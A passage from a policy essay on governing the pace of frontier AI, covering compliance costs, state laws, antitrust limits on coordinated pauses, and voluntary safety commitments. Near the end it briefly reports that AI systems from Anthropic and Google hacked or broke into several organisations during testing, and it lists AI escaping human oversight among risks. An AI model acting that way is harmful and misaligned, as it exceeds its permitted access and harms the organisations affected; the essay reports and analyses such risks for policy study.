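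But Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules discouraged incremental patents, and found no such effect on radical ones. They suggest that a company that is going to cross the threshold wants an advance big enough to be worth the cost. A frontier developer training its next flagship model is trying for a big advance, so the French result gives little reason either to fear or to hope that a modest burden would hold it back.

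The study estimates the costs of the labour rules but not their benefits. In a shorter account of the work, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen caution that the rules could still be worth having if society values job security highly enough.

A rule on the pace of AI also differs from these laws in its purpose. Its supporters want capabilities to grow more slowly, so they would welcome evidence that it had slowed them, whereas the GDPR was not passed to reduce the number of apps. They should worry more about where the burden falls. The GDPR hit small, new companies hardest, and the French rules hit modest improvements, but the danger they describe comes from a few large developers making big advances.

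### Fifty rulebooks

These costs multiply if a company has to obey many different laws. In March 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

The size of the state AI patchwork depends on what one counts. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* refers to over 1,000 AI-related laws, but most of these were bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 laws enacted in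 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) dismisses most of the 2025 bills as harmless, such as those creating study committees, but found so many substantive bills in January 2026 that a true patchwork looked likely.

Suppose ten states each pass a law that costs a developer $2 million to obey. If the laws are nearly identical, one compliance programme satisfies them all for about $2 million. If they differ only in strictness, the developer can follow the strictest one everywhere, which is roughly how Hyperdimensional describes American privacy law. If every state demands something different, the cost approaches $20 million. If two states' demands conflict, the developer may be unable to obey both, however much it spends. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt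 Schruers, gives the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it.

Frontier developers have so far had an easier time than this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), Illinois legislators borrowed from California and New York laws that require developers of large models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes. Frontier developers also generally sell across the country, so even a real patchwork, though expensive, would burden them all in much the same way, and none would have to wonder whether a rival faced a lighter law.

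Thierer wants Congress to impose a moratorium on new state AI rules while the market develops. He points to a 1998 law that blocked certain state taxes on the internet. R Street Institute backed a compromise, announced by two senators on 30 June 2025, that would have paused state rules for five years. The next day, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium altogether. In December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Brennen finds that 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 at the same point a year earlier, but that the number of laws had barely fallen.

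A patchwork of state laws is a reason to adopt a single national law at least as much as a reason to have no rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI, and a strict national law could also affect adoption.

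Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a three-year freeze because, as Keith quotes him, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Frazier's complaint that rules become outdated starts from the same premise. If the technology changes too fast for legislators to write lasting rules, they can't promise that no new rules will be needed either.

### What a cost can prove

Even an expensive rule can benefit developers if it ends a race between them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 8 points from mutual restraint and 3 from racing. Complying cost each of them 1 point, but they would be better off than in an unregulated race at any compliance cost *k* below 5 points, provided the penalty is high enough to make both hold back. If all 8 points were profit, a burden like the French one would take off about 0.2.

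Counting only the developers' payoffs, a critic who objected to cost alone would have to show that compliance takes more than 5 of the 8 points. It would be easier to show that the rule doesn't change what developers do. If they would hold back anyway, they get 8 each without the rule and 8 − *k* with it, so they lose *k* and gain nothing. If they would race regardless, because the penalty is too small or a Chinese rival is outside the law, the rule lowers their payoffs without stopping the race.

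The studies of apps, start-ups and French companies cannot show whether regulation helps AI developers coordinate. They measure how companies respond to a cost, and someone who withdraws an app because of legal fees is not waiting to see whether a rival does the same. Thierer's testimony doesn't answer the question either, because he describes innovators who want to move quickly and are held back by government. He does not discuss developers who would prefer to slow down if others did.

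People on his side can reasonably answer that whoever wants the law has the burden of proof. Compliance costs begin when a law takes effect, whereas the gain from coordination depends on adequate penalties, reliable enforcement and coverage of the important rivals. Supporters can reply that not regulating is also risky, since many developers say they are in a race they cannot stop by themselves. Bad laws can also sometimes be replaced. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI act in 2024, later endorsed a federal moratorium, and in May 2026 signed a lighter replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

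The critics have a better argument, which is that the payoff table omits users waiting for a useful model. The 8 and the 3 are payoffs to developers only. If racing mostly produces better products and little danger, a rule could leave both developers better off and everyone else worse off. Whether that is so depends on how dangerous frontier models are, which studies of apps or works councils can't establish.

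### Liability, credits and contracts

Critics of new rules do not usually argue that AI companies should be free to cause harm. Thierer wants to rely on existing remedies, including consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws, and the common law, which lets people sue for negligence. The pause that R Street Institute supported would have kept these generally applicable laws. A developer could release a model without a regulator's permission, but might have to pay damages if the model hurt someone.

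Liability works like an expected penalty, and regulators don't have to choose the right safeguard in advance. It is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose careless racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a $3 trillion disaster. That adds $30 billion in expected harm, but a company worth $1 trillion faces at most $10 billion in added expected liability, even if victims always win in court.

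Developers also learn little about their rivals from liability law. They face the same courts, but each has to guess what a judge will call negligent, and a company need not show outsiders its precautions until something goes wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House's framework of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers when other people use their products unlawfully, which would weaken liability further.

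Arbel proposes rewards instead. His main model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. He thinks a similar credit would lead AI companies to shift staff and computing power towards safety. He cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by his account, gave it 1% to 2%.

In the example, a reward can have the same effect as a penalty. If the government pays a developer 2.5 points for holding back, the developer needs the same 50% confidence in its rival as it would under a penalty of 2.5. But taxpayers have to keep paying the reward for as long as it works, whereas an effective penalty raises no money.

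But Arbel's credit would pay for safety research, which a company can do while racing. If the company gets the credit whether or not it races, the credit doesn't change which option is better for it, so it still races. The credit would do more alongside a binding rule, because it could cover part of *k*, the cost of complying. Arbel presents incentives as a complement to mandates and accepts that incentives may not bring every company up to a high standard.

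Developers would learn more about one another from his proposals for buyers. Customers who chose an AI service with a safety certificate would get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, and companies that led on safety would get priority for government contracts. A public certificate would let a developer see whether its rival had met the standard, and the credit would also cover services that foreign companies sell in the United States. But the certificate would give developers confidence in mutual restraint only if it required restraint. A certificate for resisting hackers, for example, would show that a rival's model was harder to attack but not that the rival had slowed down.

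Arbel's favourite example is Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. Ford had sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, but Volvo benefited by building a famous brand on safety. However, federal law did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968, and until then, a carmaker that fitted them had no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

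## The case that the rules would protect incumbents, and what antitrust law allows

Some critics expect frontier AI laws to favor the largest laboratories, because lawmakers may require things that only those laboratories can afford. The American seat belt law of 1968 gave neither large nor small carmakers much of an advantage, because a seat belt cost a small carmaker about as much to fit as it cost a large one. These critics accept that regulation could help AI laboratories coordinate, but fear that they would do so at the expense of smaller competitors and the public.

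### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A government can do things that no company can, such as forbid newcomers to enter a market. Companies want that power used in their favor, and they can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return.

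Stigler listed four favours that an industry might seek: cash, barriers to entry, restraints on substitute products, and price controls that stop competitors from undercutting one another. A powerful industry will usually prefer entry barriers over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Customers pay for these favours but rarely fight them. If a rule moves $300 million a year from 100 million customers to three companies, each customer loses $3 and may never notice, while each company gains $100 million and can afford lobbyists.

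One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since Congress created it in 1938. But Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the established companies objected. An industry can evidently lose control of its regulation, so AI companies won't necessarily capture theirs just because they would like to.

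Stigler's theory suggests checking whether a law would be easier for incumbents to satisfy than for newcomers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Stigler would probably have replied that industries often ask for regulation, but seldom for the kind that would ruin them. A law that was easy for Anthropic to satisfy and hard for a start-up would look much more like a favour to Anthropic than a law that let an agency stop it from training its next model.

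### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor has to charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own price immediately. It may gain even if its own costs go up, as long as its price rises by more than its average cost.

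They drew on *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. A small coal company alleged that the large mining companies had agreed with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large companies relied more on machines, so high wages would hurt them less.

A safety rule could work in the same way. Suppose it costs every AI developer $60 million a year. A laboratory with 50 million subscribers pays $1.20 per subscriber, while a competitor with 1 million pays $60. If the competitor leaves the market and the laboratory can then charge each subscriber $2 more a year without losing any, it collects an extra $100 million and is $40 million better off after paying for the rule. If it can charge only $1 more, it is $10 million worse off.

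The result depends on how much the small competitor was holding prices down. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with one another after a start-up left. The rule might therefore shut out the start-up without letting any of them raise prices, and then they would have no financial reason to want it.

Keeping newcomers out can also make mutual restraint easier, which is awkward for supporters of regulation. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two rivals but 73% with three, just below the 75% a developer needs to hold back itself. A rule that keeps the third rival out could therefore lead developers to hold back instead of racing. But two or three companies can also keep prices high more easily than ten can, so a joint slowdown by the leading laboratories under a new law would not by itself show that the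 public had gained.

### Moats and thresholds

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their interest in an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

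Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, shares the concern. He said that AI companies are "asking for barriers to entry" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). His summary was "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

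Left-wing opponents of monopoly also distrust the companies, but many want more enforcement. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argues that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but also propose a way to structure safety talks. Khan's position is compatible with strict rules for AI developers, whereas Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is an argument against having them.

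Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 and Amodei's principles are meant to do. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would scale audits to a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN. In the subscription example, exempting the small competitor reverses the rule's effect. The large laboratory still pays $60 million while the competitor pays nothing, so the laboratory can't easily raise its price, and a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs would not ask for this exemption.

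An exemption doesn't remove the barrier altogether, because a start-up still faces it once it reaches the threshold, which may be just when it begins to threaten the leaders. The barrier matters less if the other costs of reaching the threshold are much larger. If training a frontier model costs $2 billion, another $60 million for compliance adds 3%, and the price of computing power keeps out far more companies than the rule does. A limit on capability could even help challengers, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit while others caught up.

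Capture can also happen after a law has passed. An agency that sets capability thresholds needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies it would regulate. Revenue exemptions don't solve this problem, and they don't stop the companies from persuading the agency to set thresholds so high that no model reaches them. Such thresholds would spare start-ups but leave the race unchanged.

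### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies may need a law to slow down together, because antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to do so themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, and condemn them without considering their possible benefits.

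A pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors promise to develop or release less than they otherwise would. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) expects courts to resist the same argument about AI, although he thinks they might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders.

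Others are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the end. He thinks the law already protects such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the laboratories have described their plans badly. According to Clubic, he believes they could have stressed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

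To make a pause work, developers need a clear commitment, inspections, consequences for cheating, and a duty to tell one another about failed tests. These features also make the pause easier to attack in court because, as Felstead points out, each is evidence of an agreement. He illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. The first three rows of the table follow his analysis of different versions of the scheme, and the last gives his preferred alternative.

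| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What a developer can expect of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Only what public pressure brings about |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failure still restricts another's output | That they will follow the auditor's decision or break a contract |
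| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, with a risk of per se illegality | That they will keep a written promise |
| Each developer obeys a statute | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | That they will obey or face the legal penalty |

Besides federal officials, state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and customers can sue for treble damages, which are three times their loss. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. Even a 5% chance of losing such a case is an expected loss of $300 million.

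In the payoff table, this legal risk is a penalty on restraint. In the assurance game, holding back together is worth only 1 point more than racing alone. If the penalty is larger than that, antitrust law turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. Under this law, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that register their project owe only actual damages if they lose, which would be $2 billion in the example. Competitors could probably use it to test one another's models or study how to control them. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, for a limited time and subject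 to review.

### What changes when Congress makes the rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If Congress barred every developer from training a model beyond some capability threshold, each could obey without speaking to the others. They might all stop in the same week, as they would have under a private pact, but nobody could sue them for conspiring. A statute can help developers coordinate even if its penalty is modest, because it lets them stop together without the legal risk of a private pact.

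Competitors may also lobby for such a statute together. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not break the antitrust laws, even if the companies hope to eliminate competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can ask Congress together for a slowdown that they could not safely arrange between themselves. Their lobbying would also be protected if they wanted the law to keep out competitors, so critics would have to stop a self-serving law in Congress rather than through an antitrust suit.

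Informal government approval does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026 can each hire an auditor, as the accord asks, but the president's goodwill would not protect them if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

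### The car makers and smog

Antitrust officials have a historical reason to be wary of safety cooperation. In 1953, when Los Angeles was struggling with smog, the big American car companies began joint research on pollution controls through their trade association. Two years later they agreed to share their patents on these devices without royalties. The agreement spread useful inventions, but a company with a better device would gain little advantage over the others.

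In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association and General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 not to install a device that reduced crankcase fumes on cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. The complaint also alleged that they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls would not be ready until the 1967 models, although the companies could have installed them on the 1966 models.

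California law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two workable devices. In 1964 the state approved four, all from independent manufacturers. The car companies then reversed their position and said they could install their own controls on the 1966 models.

The companies settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchange of technical information, and made them license existing patents free of charge. They admitted no wrongdoing, and the government never had to prove the conspiracy. Still, they met California's deadline quickly, which is hard to reconcile with what they had told its officials.

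If the allegations were true, the companies had successfully coordinated to do less for safety, so none had to fear that a competitor would sell a cleaner car and show regulators what was possible. A binding rule ended the deadlock because it made the requirement depend on what any manufacturer could do, including those outside the arrangement.

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did something similar in Europe decades later. They worked together on technology to clean diesel exhaust, then agreed not to compete to clean it better than the law required. Clubic puts the resulting fine at about a billion dollars. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI laboratories could face a similar charge if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

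A pacing agreement is meant to delay dangerous capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of delaying a safeguard such as a pollution filter. But a new AI model might be better both at hacking and at refusing to help hackers, so an agreement to hold it back would delay a danger and a safeguard together. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the companies had paused to protect the public or to avoid paying for the safeguard.

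### The 2026 exemption dispute

Amodei's September essay raised the possibility of "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. According to Holland & Knight, he wanted companies to coordinate on requiring any model that could do something dangerous, such as break into software on its own, to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

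OpenAI disagreed. Three days after the essay, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Both companies may have been right. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the talks as apparently about safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow down. Competitors can usually compare safety tests with little legal risk, but a joint limit on training would be risky under the Sherman Act.

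Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill on 23 July, five days before the employees' letter. They present it mainly as a defence against foreign laboratories that copy American models by querying them millions of times (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it.

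NDTV Profit describes the bill as a narrow exemption for sharing information. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further. Competitors could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, under these conditions:

- **Purpose:** The agreement must be exclusively for reducing listed security risks, with at most an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. The list includes AI that helps people make biological or cyber weapons, that escapes human oversight, or that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.
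- **Notice:** The companies must first describe the risk and the restriction in writing to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They do not need approval, and the department must keep the notice from the public.
- **Burden of proof:** If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.
- **Injunctions:** The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove this, or if it would probably increase security risks overall.

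The purpose test could be hard to pass. If three developers each saved $500 million on computing power by delaying a training run, a customer's lawyer would argue that the saving was a substantial part of the reason for the delay. The companies' internal emails would probably become the main evidence. The exemption would reduce the legal risk without eliminating it, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against a pause.

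More importantly for coordination, the bill would permit restraint without requiring it. It contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of an agreement or leaves one. Permission might be enough in an assurance game, because the developers could discuss restraint openly. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because the developers might write penalties into a contract, but nobody could make a reluctant rival sign it. Secrecy also limits the benefit, since a developer outside the agreement could not read the notice to learn what the others had promised.

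The administration was unreceptive. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

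Even so, the idea had some support in Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to it at the end of November. No exemption had become law by then.

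The Schiff–Banks bill follows a 2015 law that gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. That law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, although the House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035.

### Routes that already exist

Many antitrust lawyers think the companies can do a good deal without a new law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts for their views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Most of them reject an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies.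 One warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The two agencies could also issue general guidance, as they did in 2014, when they said that sharing technical details of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they are now writing new ones. One of the Chamber's experts thinks an independent standards body could also deal with safety under current law.

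These routes suit some kinds of coordination better than others. The cybersecurity guidance covered information like the signatures of malicious software, and an AI equivalent could easily cover reports of accidents or ways to trick a model. Mondaq cautions that such guidance would not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A letter may therefore be enough for the mildest forms of coordination, but the legality of a joint slowdown would remain in doubt.

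Guidance is also easy to take back. The Justice Department relaunched its business review letters on 8 July 2026 with an open invitation to companies. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter describes only what the department itself intends to do, so customers and state attorneys general can still sue, although a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive.

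One of the Chamber's experts opposes an exemption and argues that the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public. The expert thinks the government should regulate frontier AI in advance instead of trusting these developers to make agreements among themselves.

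## The case for coordination without binding law, and how voluntary commitments have fared

That expert doubts that developers will protect the public unless a government makes them. Supporters of voluntary coordination can reply that developers already take precautions that no law requires, and that a promise can take effect sooner than a statute. Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and six were there by mid-October, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical of such promises, but it grants that they let companies try different approaches and follow the same practices in countries with different laws.

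### Policies, a forum and a reputation

The simplest tool is a published safety policy, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. If every developer publishes a similar one, each can see when the others intend to hold back, without anyone signing an agreement. In the assurance game, that could raise a developer's confidence in its rival above the 75% it needs.

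Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety policies into practice. As of April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI was a member, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). But Thomas notes that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, so a company that dislikes its standards can leave or never join.

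Amodei puts more weight on reputation. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a precaution is practical, and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to adopt it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

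The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose a developer that races while its rival holds back loses staff worth 2.5 points, and the rival hires them. Racing alone then earns 7.5 instead of 10, and holding back alone earns 2.5 instead of 0. Each developer now holds back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to, just as it would with an expected fine of 2.5 points. But recruits can punish a developer that races only if a more careful one is hiring. If both race, each still earns 3, whereas the fine would leave each with 0.5.

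Nobody has measured whether recruits' opinions are worth close to 2.5 points, and the main evidence is Amodei's recollection. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Amodei also admits that a company influences its rivals more when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

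### Agreed triggers for a pause

A good reputation doesn't tell a developer when to stop. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that does. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
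3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer, perhaps with an auditor, finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Unlike a general moratorium, Alaga and Schuett's scheme stops no work until a test finds a danger. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their scheme also covers what that laboratory's rivals should do. They describe four versions, whose antitrust risks are compared in the previous section.

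| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or an outside body | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
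| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what already happens, and it can adapt quickly because public expectations change faster than contracts or laws. But Alaga and Schuett prefer all three alternatives to it, because a single developer that ignores public pressure might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract binds developers more firmly, but courts are often reluctant to force a company to do what it promised and may only make it pay a penalty. A developer would profit from breaking the agreement if the penalty were $1 billion and the paused model would earn $3 billion.

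They think a mutual auditor comes close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Eventually, they want the law to require pauses, though they expect some companies to lobby for weak requirements and some regulators to be reluctant to enforce them.

The leading developer might also trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, while a developer that has fallen behind might want one to catch up. If developers keep improving their methods during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ends. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits because nobody had tried it.

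Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the third step. Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported that its own systems had hacked three organisations. But according to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google did not report it until four months later, on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Developers did warn one another, but no agreement had settled in advance what the others should pause, or for how long.

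### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

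The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only seven companies belonged to a forum that clearly shared information on risks.

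Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure must be wrong, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%. A zero might reflect secrecy as much as neglect, since companies have good reason not to disclose security details that could help thieves.

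Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Membership may not have caused this difference, which weakens it as evidence for voluntary coordination. All six members had also signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' business better. We also cannot tell from the scores whether any company behaved differently because of its promise.

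The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to mutual restraint. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit (ETO, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), held in Paris in February 2025.

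Many missed that deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that month that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve published policies. The eight signatories without one included all three from China.

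*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause.

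This is a demanding standard for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new practices. The study covers what companies wrote down, and their conduct may be better or worse.

Vague promises are a particular problem for coordination. If a developer promises to consider a pause "as appropriate", its rivals can't tell when it will stop or whether it has broken its word. The law may encourage such wording. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That makes a voluntary promise partly binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

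### If a competitor goes ahead

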